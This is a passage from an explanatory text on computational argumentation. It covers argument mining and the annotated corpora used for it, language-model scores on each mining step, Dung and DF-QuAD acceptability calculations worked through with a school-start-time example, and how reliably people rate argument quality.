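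The winning design is also used in teaching. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes MAIKE, a chatbot that helps students revise essays. Several generators write questions, one about weak parts of the argument and the others about the essay's cogency, its rhetorical effectiveness and how reasonably it deals with other views. A Judge then selects one question, giving priority to those that address a weakness the system has diagnosed and that the student can answer without further research. The second criterion makes sense in a classroom, but it would count against asking whether Lee has studied teenagers, which nobody can answer from the text. MAIKE then discusses the chosen question with the student, who must work out the answer.

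## How is an argument's structure extracted from text, and what can be computed from it?

Critical questions help only if they concern an argument that the text contains. Many systems in the 2025 shared task failed at this because they misread who was arguing for what. Argument mining addresses the problem by turning a text into a graph, where nodes are statements and arrows show which statements support or attack others. Programs can then calculate which arguments survive the objections to them. This calculation is easy, and most of the difficulty is in extracting the correct graph.

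### From a text to a graph

Suppose that the parent puts the school argument in a letter that begins "I have two daughters at the school". Mining the letter takes four steps:

1. **Find the argumentative segments.** The sentence about the daughters gives no reason for anything, so the program drops it and keeps the other three.
2. **Label the claims and premises.** Researchers in this field usually call a conclusion a claim. "So" marks the last sentence as the claim, and the other two are premises.
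3. **Link them.** Both premises support the claim. If the parent had added "Admittedly, football practice would end in the dark", the program should record an attack.
4. **Name the scheme.** The first link is an argument from expert opinion, and the second is an argument from correlation to cause.

Longer texts complicate the second step, because a statement can be the conclusion of one inference and a premise of the next. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) handled this in student essays with three labels. The major claim is the writer's position on the topic, claims are for or against that position, and premises support or attack a claim or another premise.

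The third step is also complicated because premises can support a conclusion separately or together. Lee's recommendation would be some reason to open at 10 even if nobody had studied marks, so the parent's two premises are convergent. "A later start lengthens sleep" and "longer sleep raises marks" are linked, because neither supports the conclusion without the other. Stab and Gurevych left this distinction out of their labels. Theorists still dispute it, and it is often unclear which kind a real text contains.

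### Toulmin's model

Mining can also extract a more detailed structure. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts. The table applies them to the half of the school argument that is about sleep.

| Part | What it does | In the school argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the arguer wants others to accept | Our schools should open at 10. |
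| Data | Gives the facts the claim starts from | Pupils who sleep longer get better marks. |
| Warrant | Licenses the step from data to claim | A later start lengthens sleep, and longer sleep raises marks. |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | Trials in similar schools found both effects. |
| Qualifier | Says how strongly the claim holds | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Names conditions in which the claim fails | Unless pupils respond by going to bed later |

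(Toulmin's rebuttal is an exception, whereas Pollock used the word for an argument against the conclusion.)

The main contribution of Toulmin's model is the warrant, which lets a critic challenge the inference from reason to conclusion and lets the arguer defend it. Earlier diagrams showed that inference only as an arrow, which could not itself be questioned. But the parent's letter contains only the claim and the data, so an analyst has to supply the contents of the other four boxes. The boxes are also hard to tell apart. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) notes that numerous studies have criticised the model for unclear definitions and for the way it separates its elements. A school trial, for example, could be data for the claim or backing for the warrant. The corpora that follow use simpler labels.

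### The annotated corpora

To train and test mining programs, researchers need texts in which people have marked the arguments. Stab and Gurevych's corpus has 402 essays, which students posted on an online forum to get feedback. It contains 147,271 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and 6,089 components: 751 major claims, 1,506 claims and 3,832 premises. About a third of the text is not argumentative.

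Three annotators independently marked 80 of the essays. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), was 0.88 for major claims, 0.83 for premises and 0.64 for claims. For links, it was 0.71 for support and 0.74 for attack. When one annotator called a sentence a claim, another called it a premise 31% of the time, so even the distinction between a claim and a premise is partly a matter of interpretation. A single annotator labeled the remaining 322 essays. The corpus also has 3,613 support links but only 219 attack links, so it provides few examples of objections to learn from.

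Spoken debate contains more conflict and is messier. The US2016 corpus covers televised debates from the 2016 US presidential campaign and the reactions to them on Reddit. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) reports that the corpus has 97,999 words in 8,937 segments, and that agreement between annotators on an 11.3% sample was 0.61 (Cohen's kappa). In one of the paper's examples, Donald Trump said that nobody would be talking about illegal immigration if it weren't for him, and followed this with several statements that sound like reasons. Most of them only restate the point, so an annotator who marks them all as premises makes the argument look better supported than it is.

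The third main source is *The Moral Maze*, the BBC programme that also supplied speeches for the early work on critical questions. In each episode, panellists cross-examine witnesses about a moral issue. *QTMM2012c+* describes an annotated corpus of five episodes from 2012. *Argument Corpora*, a list from ARG-tech, the argument technology centre at the University of Dundee, includes a further 65,000 words of unanalysed transcripts. *QT30* covers a later and much larger corpus of 280,000 words, from 30 episodes of another BBC programme, *Question Time*, from 2020 and 2021.

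Annotators agree least about schemes. In one project reviewed by Visser and colleagues, annotators with minimal training reached a kappa of 0.1, which rose to 0.307 after more training and better guidelines. Another project used only three broad schemes, and its kappa still ranged from 0.364 to 0.848. Two trained annotators did better on the first debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton, where Visser, Lawrence and colleagues report "substantial" agreement in *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*. Some arguments may not fit any scheme. When Walton tried to sort a set of political arguments into fourteen schemes, 37.1% fitted none.

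### How well language models do each step

Three recent papers cover most of the process. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven models on 46 tasks from older research on argumentation. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) prompts OpenAI models one step at a time and compares the resulting graphs with diagrams from a textbook. It uses GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini but reports a single set of scores, listed in the table as "GPT pipeline". The table also draws on *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) for the labelling of links.

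Most of the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the program finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

| Step | Test | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the segments | Web texts, exact boundaries | GPT-4.1 | F1 0.21 | Ajjour and colleagues |
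| Find the segments | 42 textbook arguments, same content | GPT pipeline | F1 0.76 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Find the main conclusion | 42 textbook arguments | GPT pipeline | 92.5% correct | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Label major claims, claims and premises | Student essays, correct segments supplied | GPT pipeline | F1 0.63 | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Find the links | 42 textbook arguments | GPT pipeline | 80.6% correct | Pirozelli and colleagues |
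| Label pairs as support, attack or neither | Short texts, correct segments supplied | GPT-4.1 | F1 0.81 | *The Argument is the Explanation* |
| Name the scheme | Online debates, seven labels | Llama 3.3 70B | F1 about 0.33 | Ajjour and colleagues |

The first two rows differ so much mainly because the tests differ in how strictly they treat segment boundaries. Exact matching counts a segment with one extra word as an error, although the exact boundary rarely matters for judging an argument. On the student essays, Pirozelli and colleagues' pipeline scored 0.33 with exact matching but about 0.82 when they accepted segments reasonably similar to the annotated ones. In 2016, Stab and Gurevych's much simpler program, trained on the essays, scored 0.87 at marking each word as inside or outside a component, against 0.89 for people. Such a program learns where these particular annotators place boundaries,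 information that a model working from a prompt doesn't have.

Errors in the links matter more, and the length of the text seems to affect them greatly. The textbook arguments average 332 characters. When Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct segments, their pipeline found links with an F1 of 0.52 in short medical abstracts but 0.23 in the longer student essays. A system that other researchers trained in 2022 reached 0.56 on the essays, even though it also had to find the segments. Training on the corpus still helps a good deal. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models now have the best results on the standard corpora, although it is difficult to trace why such a model assigned a particular link.

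*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) measured how well GPT-5.2, the newest model in this group of studies, judges whether a statement is for or against a given thesis. It was right 91.9% of the time on a collection from debate websites, and 78.0% of the time on a collection with a third option, "no argument". This task is easier than mining, because a sentence can oppose a 10 a.m. start without answering any particular point the parent made. Across the models in the study, the most common mistake on the second collection was to treat a neutral statement as an argument, and a miner that did the same would report reasons that the text doesn't give.

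Naming the scheme is the weakest step. Of the three open models for which Ajjour and colleagues break down results, the best, Llama 3.3 70B, scored about 0.33 (worked back from its average over five tasks). Calvo Figueras and Agerri report that an older attempt with BERT, a language model from 2018, got 27.5% of cases right with seven categories. Trained people also struggle with schemes, so the categories are probably part of the problem. A tool that picks its critical questions by scheme will use the wrong list if the label is wrong.

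All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may well do better. The highest meaningful score is unclear, because a model that matched the annotations perfectly would agree with the annotators more often than they agree with one another.

### Premises that nobody states

An argument that leaves premises unstated, as the school argument does, is called an enthymeme. Recovering the missing premises is arguably the hardest part of mining, though reported scores on it are high. Two annotators rated the implicit premises in Pirozelli and colleagues' graphs at 2.86 out of 3 on average. In one of Ajjour and colleagues' tasks, the model must choose which of two candidate warrants fits an argument. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 on this task when given a few examples.

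But a real text does not come with two candidates. In the other steps an annotator can point to words on the page, but an unstated premise has none, and several different premises could fill the same gap. The parent may be assuming that longer sleep raises every pupil's marks, that it raises most pupils' marks a little, or only that it does no harm and might help. The first is easy to refute and the last hardly supports a 10 o'clock start, so choosing between them largely decides how good the argument is. The standard corpora offer little help, since neither of the two that Pirozelli and colleagues used marks implicit premises.

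Some unstated premises are too obvious to mention, and others are ones the arguer would rather nobody examined. One of the textbook arguments is that God must inspire beavers, because they build complex dams without the centuries of accumulated knowledge that people needed. The pipeline added the premise that divine inspiration is the correct explanation for any complex animal behaviour that natural or cultural causes cannot explain. This addition is useful because it makes the doubtful step explicit. In other graphs the pipeline added trivial premises, and one of those graphs lists the same premise twice.

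If a model fills the gap in the parent's argument with a sensible, modest assumption that the parent never considered, the judge assesses a better argument than the one in the letter. When the same model wrote the argument and reconstructs it, it is easy to mistake the repaired version for what the argument meant all along. Conclusions can also go unstated, and Pirozelli and colleagues' system could not handle such arguments.

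### Dung's frameworks

If the graph is finished and correct, we can work out which of its arguments are acceptable using only the attacks between them, as the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed in 1995. *TRACE* calls this part of argumentation theory "the accounting".

An abstract argumentation framework is a pair (Args, Att), where Args is a set of arguments and Att lists which of them attack which. Each argument is a single node. A premise, the conclusion it supports and the inference between them all go inside the node, and an attack on any of them counts as an attack on the whole. The definitions build on each other:

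- A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member of S attacks another member or itself.
- S defends an argument a if, for every argument b that attacks a, some member of S attacks b.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

A simple procedure finds the grounded extension. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects everything that the accepted arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. Formally, if F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, the grounded extension of a finite framework is the set reached by starting with the empty set and applying F until the result stops growing.

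The following case uses the second premise of the school argument and leaves Lee out.

- **A:** Pupils who sleep longer get better marks, so our schools should open at 10.
- **B:** Household income explains the marks, because richer pupils have quieter homes and also do better at school.
- **C:** A study compared pupils with the same household income, and those who slept longer still got better marks.

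B attacks A, and C attacks B. B answers the critical question about other explanations by offering one. Someone who argues B accepts that long sleepers get better marks but disputes the step from there to A's conclusion, so B undercuts A.

Nothing attacks C, so F(∅) = {C}. C defends A by attacking B, A's only attacker, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}.

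Then somebody produces a fourth argument:

- **D:** The journal has withdrawn the study in C because its data were wrong.

D attacks C, and nothing attacks D. Now F(∅) = {D}. With C rejected, B has no accepted attacker, so F({D}) = {B, D}, and the calculation stops there. A is no longer accepted, although nobody has said anything new about sleep, marks or school hours. This is a simple case of defeasible reasoning. The proposal may still survive, because Lee's recommendation is a separate argument for the same conclusion, which D does not affect.

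Some disputes have no unattacked argument to start from. If Lee recommends 10 o'clock and an equally qualified researcher recommends 9, each recommendation attacks the other. The grounded extension is then empty, so the method accepts neither. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest conflict-free sets that defend all their members. This dispute has two, one for each expert's recommendation. A cautious user accepts only arguments that belong to every preferred extension, and a bolder one accepts any argument that belongs to at least one. The first rule accepts neither recommendation and the second accepts both, so a school board can't use either rule to choose an hour.

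### Graded scores

Under Dung's method, once C has defeated B, A is as acceptable as if nobody had objected. That seems too favorable to A if C is one small study. Graded semantics replace "accepted" or "rejected" with a strength between 0 and 1. One of the best known is DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and colleagues introduced in 2016.

Each argument a gets a base score τ(a), its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. When a has attackers b₁ to bₙ and no supporters, its final strength is

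σ(a) = τ(a) × (1 − σ(b₁)) × … × (1 − σ(bₙ)).

An attacker of strength 1 therefore reduces a's strength to 0, and an attacker of strength 0 has no effect. The full method also includes supporters. It combines the attackers' strengths into one value, v₋ = 1 − (1 − σ(b₁)) × … × (1 − σ(bₙ)), and the supporters' strengths into v₊ in the same way. If v₋ is at least as large as v₊, a's strength is τ(a) − τ(a) × (v₋ − v₊). Otherwise it is τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × (v₊ − v₋).

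With a base score of 0.5 for every argument, the case with A, B and C works out as follows:

- C has no attackers, so σ(C) = 0.5.
- σ(B) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.
- σ(A) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

The strength of A under each set of arguments shows how the two methods differ.

| Arguments on the table | Dung: is A accepted? | DF-QuAD: strength of A |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | 0.5 |
| A and B | No | 0.25 |
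| A, B and C | Yes | 0.375 |
| A, B, C and D | No | 0.3125 |

C restores only half of what B took from A's score, and D lowers A's score much less than it does under Dung's method. This is an improvement if C is weak evidence, because some doubt about income should remain. But if the journal really has withdrawn the study, C should count for nothing and A should drop back to 0.25. DF-QuAD gives that result only if D has a base score of 1.

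The methods can also lead to different decisions. A board that accepts any argument with a strength above 0.5 would reject A in the third row, where Dung's method accepts it. A could never pass with these base scores, since attacks only lower its strength. If A's base score were 0.8, its strength in the third row would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the board would accept it. The decision therefore depends on the base score, which the calculation takes as given. In some recent systems, a language model supplies both the graph and the base scores used to reach a decision.

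### What the calculation cannot check

Both methods take the graph as given, and one misplaced arrow can reverse the result. Suppose the program draws C's attack at A instead of B because C is about income and marks. Then B and C both attack A and nothing attacks either of them, so Dung's method rejects A when it should accept it. If the program misses B, A stands because the graph contains no objection to it.

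Pirozelli and colleagues' figure for links, 80.6%, gives a rough sense of the risk. If a program gets each link right that often and its errors are independent, it gets both links right in the case with A, B and C about 65% of the time, and all the links right in a ten-link graph about 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, because errors are probably not independent and many would leave the verdict unchanged. Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the structures varied considerably when they reran their system on the same text. A user shown one graph and an exact-looking answer calculated from it would not see this variation.

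Even a perfect graph does not show whether the premises are true. In the three-argument case, A is accepted because nobody has challenged C. If a language model made up the study that C cites, A is still accepted until somebody looks for the study and adds D. A text full of claims that nobody has had time to check will therefore do well under this method. DF-QuAD can represent such doubts in the base score of C, but someone must first judge how good C is and choose the number.

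## Do people agree when they rate the quality of arguments?

DF-QuAD needs a base score for every argument, and people usually get such scores by asking raters. Since 2016, computational linguists have collected hundreds of thousands of argument ratings to train and test programs. The raters agree only modestly, and many of the questions they answer are about how appealing an argument is, so a high rating is weak evidence of good reasoning.

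### A taxonomy with fifteen dimensions

Early programs for scoring arguments each measured something different, such as the persuasiveness of a forum post or the clarity of an essay's thesis. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) combined these measures with the theoretical literature in one taxonomy of fifteen dimensions. The three main dimensions are cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, which correspond to the logical, rhetorical and dialectical perspectives on argument. The other twelve are eleven sub-dimensions and a rating of overall quality. Researchers have since also tried the taxonomy as a reward for training models.

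The table also gives results from three expert raters. Alpha measures their agreement, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The last column shows how closely scores on each dimension followed scores for overall quality.

| Dimension | An argument scores well if | Alpha | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | 0.44 | 0.84 |
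| Local acceptability | the premises deserve belief | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Local relevance | the premises bear on the conclusion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Local sufficiency | the premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| **Effectiveness** | it persuades its audience | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Credibility | it makes the author seem worth believing | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Emotional appeal | it creates feelings that open the audience to the argument | 0.26 | 0.30 |
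| Clarity | the language is correct, unambiguous and no more complex than necessary | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Appropriateness | the style suits the issue | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Arrangement | the parts come in the right order | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| **Reasonableness** | it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Global acceptability | the audience accepts the use of these arguments and the way the author states them | 0.44 | 0.71 |
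| Global relevance | it helps people reach a conclusion on the issue | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Global sufficiency | it rebuts the objections one could anticipate | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| **Overall quality** | it is good, all things considered | 0.51 | – |

"Local" dimensions concern the link between an argument's premises and its conclusion, and "global" ones concern what the argument adds to the wider discussion. The school argument would score low on global sufficiency because the parent doesn't mention the buses. Credibility here means how credible the parent seems. Lee's credibility as an expert instead affects the acceptability and sufficiency of the premises.

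### How far three experts agreed

Wachsmuth and colleagues took 320 short texts from online debate portals, ten for each side of 16 issues. Three of the researchers scored every text from 1 to 3 on every dimension, and all three considered 304 of the texts to be arguments.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

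α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

For numerical scores, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same argument. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores picked at random from the whole set. (When scores only give an order, a distance based on ranks replaces the squared difference.)

Suppose two raters score four arguments (1, 1), (3, 3), (1, 2) and (2, 3). They agree on two and differ by one point on the other two, so Dₒ is 0.5. The eight scores are well spread, which makes Dₑ about 1.71 and alpha about 0.71. If the scores were instead (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), the raters would still agree on two arguments and differ by one point on two, but Dₑ would be only about 0.43 and alpha about −0.17. Six of these eight scores are 1, so two people scoring at random would have agreed at least as often.

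All three experts gave the same score for global sufficiency 44.7% of the time, slightly more often than for overall quality (44.1%). Alpha was still much lower for global sufficiency because most texts got the lowest score. Only one of the 304 texts had a majority score of 3, which means that almost nobody on these debate portals answered the objections to their own argument.

Krippendorff advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between about 0.67 and 0.8. Every dimension is well below both thresholds, and the table overstates agreement among the three experts because each figure covers only the two who agreed most. In a pilot study where seven of the researchers rated 20 comments, alpha for the whole group was at most 0.22.

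Wachsmuth and colleagues consider the corpus suitable for testing programs, partly because at least two of the three experts gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension. But if three people chose among three scores at random, at least two would match 78% of the time.

Cogency and effectiveness correlate at 0.81, but this doesn't show whether cogent arguments persuade real readers, because no audience was involved. The same expert judged how cogent a text was and guessed how persuasive it would be, and an expert who liked a text may have scored it higher on both. Effectiveness had much weaker correlations with clarity (0.35) and emotional appeal (0.31), though most texts got the middle score for emotional appeal, which left little variation to correlate with effectiveness.

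### Do crowd workers use the same standards?

The 320 texts came from a larger collection in which crowd workers compared arguments and explained their choices in their own words. Other researchers sorted these explanations into 17 types of reason. In the companion study *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) compared the reasons with the experts' scores for 736 pairs of arguments.

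Most of the workers' reasons matched the theory. The experts had always given a lower score for global acceptability to arguments that workers rejected as abusive, and nearly always a lower score for clarity to those that workers called unclear. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between the workers' overall preference and the experts' scores was highest for overall quality, at 0.64, and 0.59 for both cogency and effectiveness. However, workers' complaints that an argument had no credible evidence or facts, which bear on its reasoning, corresponded only loosely to the experts' scores for local acceptability (0.49) and credibility (0.52).

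The workers' most common reason for preferring an argument, given for 536 of the 736 pairs, was that it had more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning. This category is too broad to show whether they noticed better reasoning or just more material.

The researchers then paid crowd workers to score the 304 arguments on all fifteen dimensions, with ten ratings per argument. They concluded that the crowd did almost as well as the experts, which seems generous for cogency. The crowd's average scores agreed with the experts' at an alpha of 0.54 for appropriateness, but only 0.27 for cogency and 0.18 for local sufficiency. When the researchers combined the ratings with MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each rater is, agreement rose to 0.38 for cogency and fell to 0.26 for appropriateness. They also split the ten ratings into two groups of five. On cogency, one group's average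 agreed with the experts at 0.38 and the other's at 0.05, so a school board that hired five strangers to rate the parent's reasoning could not know how closely their average would match the experts'.

### Scales, pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

*Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) explains why scoring arguments one at a time is difficult. Raters have different ideas of what deserves a 2. They may also see the step from 1 to 2 as larger than the step from 2 to 3, which makes averaging the scores misleading. Someone who doesn't know the subject may have no idea where to start. It is easier to choose the better of two arguments, but the number of pairs grows quickly. A set of n arguments has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 32 arguments have 496.

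Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, had people rate single arguments and compare pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by average Cohen's kappa, was 0.10 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs. Some of this gap comes from the study's design. The researchers chose pairs whose single scores differed by at least 0.2, which removed many close calls. The questions also differed. Raters said whether they would recommend a single argument themselves, but for a pair they said which argument most people would prefer, and two people with opposite tastes can agree about that.

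The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into a score for each argument. It gives every argument i a positive strength pᵢ, and the probability that a rater prefers i to j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Suppose C is the original school argument, B is C with a trial added, and A is B with a costing added. Six of nine raters choose A over B, and six of nine others choose B over C. The strengths that best fit these results are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two thirds. The model then predicts that A would beat C 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the time, although nobody compared them. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would give the same predictions.

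Gienapp and colleagues also allow ties. They multiply the opponent's strength by a number θ, which is 1 if raters can always choose and larger if they often can't. If A has strength 4, B has strength 2 and θ = 1.5, A beats B with probability 4/(4 + 1.5 × 2) ≈ 0.57, B beats A with probability 2/(2 + 1.5 × 4) = 0.25, and they tie with probability of about 0.18.

Because the model estimates missing comparisons, researchers don't have to collect them all. Gienapp and colleagues tested this on 20 topics from an older dataset that had five judgements for every pair. They used one judgement per pair for a selection of pairs, which was 14% of the usual number of judgements, and got a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the full one. When they used the same number of judgements on fewer pairs, with four raters for each, the correlation fell to 0.86. Using one rater per pair is therefore efficient,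 but researchers then can't measure whether raters agree.

The model also assumes that a single ranking exists. If two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for each pair. Such circles seem uncommon. Toledo and colleagues checked 892 sets of three arguments and found a consistent order in 96.2% of them.

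### What the datasets ask

The main datasets differ in the question their raters answered.

In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) built UKPConvArg1, the collection used in the studies of crowd workers' reasons. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) repeated Toledo and colleagues' task on a larger scale. Their dataset is often called IBM-ArgQ-30k. Gienapp and colleagues used their own method to build Webis-ArgQuality-20, which covers 1,271 arguments.

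| Dataset | What raters decide | Items | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg1 | Which argument is more convincing, or are they equal? | 16,927 pairs | 5 | Not reported |
| The fifteen-dimension corpus | How good is the argument on each dimension, from 1 to 3? | 320 arguments | 3 | Alpha 0.26 to 0.51 (best pair of raters) |
| IBM, single arguments (2019) | Would you recommend it to a friend for use as it stands in a speech? | 6,257 arguments | 15–17 | Kappa 0.10 |
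| IBM, pairs (2019) | Which argument would most people prefer? | About 14,000 pairs | 15–17 | Kappa 0.42 |
| IBM-ArgQ-30k | Would you recommend it to a friend for use as it stands in a speech? | 30,497 arguments | 10 | Kappa 0.12 |
| Webis-ArgQuality-20 | Which argument is better logically, rhetorically and dialectically? | 13,952 pairs | 1 | Not measurable |

Habernal and Gurevych asked workers to judge convincingness because they see persuasion as the main goal of argumentation. They told workers not to judge whether the proposition under debate was true. This discouraged people from voting for their own opinion, but it gave them little reason to check the premises. In one pair, an argument for compulsory physical education includes the unsourced claim that "112,000 people have died in the year 2011 so far" from lack of exercise. Four of the five workers preferred it to its rival, and one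 explained that it "uses statistics". The fifth called the two arguments equal because neither cited evidence. The rival was poor, so the majority may well have been right about which argument was more convincing, but that label does not mean that the premise is acceptable.

The IBM question is about whether an argument would be useful in a speech. Toledo and colleagues expected it to favour efficient phrasing and penalise typing errors. In IBM-ArgQ-30k, the statement that "racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor" has the maximum score of 1, although it offers no evidence. Arguments in the dataset are limited to 210 characters, which leaves little room for evidence. The original school argument, at 131 characters, would fit, but a version that described the trial, the costs and the buses would not.

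Gretz and colleagues had three experienced annotators rate 100 of the arguments on ten of the taxonomy's dimensions. The best and worst fifths of the dataset differed most in global relevance (by 0.72 points on a three-point scale) and effectiveness (by 0.64). The best arguments were also rated higher on the other eight dimensions, so the dataset's scores partly reflect cogency. But high-scoring arguments differ from low-scoring ones mainly in whether they address the topic and make their point persuasively.

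Webis-ArgQuality-20 has separate ratings for logical quality, so it comes closest to measuring cogency. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) note that its quality control consisted of hiring workers whose earlier tasks had an approval rate of at least 95%. Each pair has only one judgement, so careful judgements can't be distinguished from careless ones in the data. This also complicates tests of models against these judgements. The best model in their study reached a kappa of 0.493 with them.

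### What else moves raters

**Agreement with the conclusion.** Researchers expect raters to favour conclusions they already believe, and try to prevent this. In UKPConvArg1 and the IBM pairs, both arguments defend the same side, so liking the conclusion gives no reason to prefer either. Single arguments lack this safeguard, and the IBM instructions simply tell raters to disregard their own opinion. When UKPConvArg1 workers judged their own position, 66% of the judgements were neutral, 20% matched the side under discussion and 14% opposed it. Habernal and Gurevych infer from this that there is no systematic bias. With this split, individual biases could partly cancel out in an average, but raters may still have let their opinions affect their ratings.

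*Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, a survey by Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), describes two studies of persuasion, one on the audience's personality and the other on its political and religious views. Both indicated that such factors often affect persuasion more than the argument's language does. Because these studies measured persuasion, they don't show how much a person's views distort a considered rating of cogency.

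Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested whether an argument's emotional tone changes how convincing people find it. They had GPT-4o rewrite arguments to make them more or less emotional without changing their content. People then compared the original and rewritten versions with a different argument for the same position. Across five collections of English and German arguments, the change in emotion left the verdict the same in roughly 54% to 62% of cases.

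When the verdict did change, the direction depended on the material. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about eight percentage points. In a German collection on health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%, perhaps because readers wanted facts. Some of these changes may have occurred because people don't always give the same answer twice. The experiment is still stronger evidence than the correlations in the fifteen-dimension corpus, because it varies the emotion while keeping the content nearly constant.

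**Style.** Workers in the companion study preferred an argument for being clear or well written in 86 of the 736 pairs, and rejected one for its grammar, humour or sarcasm in 55. In IBM-ArgQ-30k, an argument for student loans that misspells "excellent" scored 0.05, but it is also circular, so the misspelling doesn't fully explain the low score. Clear writing helps people judge reasoning because they can't assess premises they don't understand, but a spelling mistake doesn't make a premise any less true.

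In IBM-ArgQ-30k, length correlates with the score at about 0.21 despite the tight length limit. Gretz and colleagues conclude that length does not indicate quality, and the correlation is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in scores. The predictions of their best program, which read the text, correlated with the scores at 0.52, accounting for about 27%. Length may be a bigger problem where it varies more. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, report that a length bias in a corpus rated on the fifteen dimensions kept their results from being fully valid. Longer arguments often contain more reasons, so a fair rater might prefer them somewhat, but a program trained on the ratings can't separate the effect of extra words from the effect of extra reasons.

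### Noise or real differences?

If disagreement is noise, the remedy is to average more raters. Gretz and colleagues split the ten ratings of each argument into two groups of five, and the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory shows what this implies. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the average ratings of two groups of five correlate at 0.42, the ratings of two individuals correlate at about 0.13. Groups of ten would correlate at about 0.59, and groups would need around sixty raters to reach 0.9. Noisy labels are therefore usable in bulk, for example to compare two programs over thousands of arguments, even when the score of any one argument is doubtful.

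Averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If most people are impressed by an unsourced statistic, the average of sixty ratings will still favor the argument. Common ways of cleaning the data can make this worse. The weighted average in IBM-ArgQ-30k counts each rater in proportion to how well they usually agree with others. Suppose nine raters with a weight of 0.15 approve of the school argument, and a tenth, with a weight of 0.05, rejects it because Lee has studied only adult shift workers. A simple average gives 0.9, but the weighted score is 1.35/1.40 ≈ 0.96. The weights usefully reduce the influence of people who click at random, but they also reduce the influence of a rater who is often the only one to check the premises.

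The choice of formula also greatly affects the ranking. Gretz and colleagues compared their weighted average with MACE and found that the two differed on which argument was better in roughly 20% of pairs.

Raters may instead disagree because they have different knowledge, values and standards. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes a movement among language researchers to preserve such differences. For example, they train models on each person's labels or on the full distribution of answers, and investigate why people disagree. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) recommends this approach for arguments. Few datasets allow it, since only 24 of the 103 reviewed in the paper include the raters' individual labels.

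A single score can hide the differences this approach is meant to preserve. If half the raters prefer argument A for its evidence and half prefer argument B for its brevity, the Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal strength. It does the same when every rater finds them equally good. A program that predicts a tie matches the label in both cases, even though no rater in the first case thinks the arguments are equally good.

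Whether disagreement between raters reflects a mistake or a difference in perspective probably depends on the dimension they are rating. Persuasiveness varies between audiences, so if an argument convinces 60% of readers, that split is the correct answer and a majority label discards it. Sufficiency is less a matter of taste. Two people can reasonably demand different amounts of evidence, but a rater who overlooks that Lee studied only shift workers has made a mistake. Recording that mistake as a perspective would show the school board more accurately what raters think, but it wouldn't help the board judge whether the argument is cogent.

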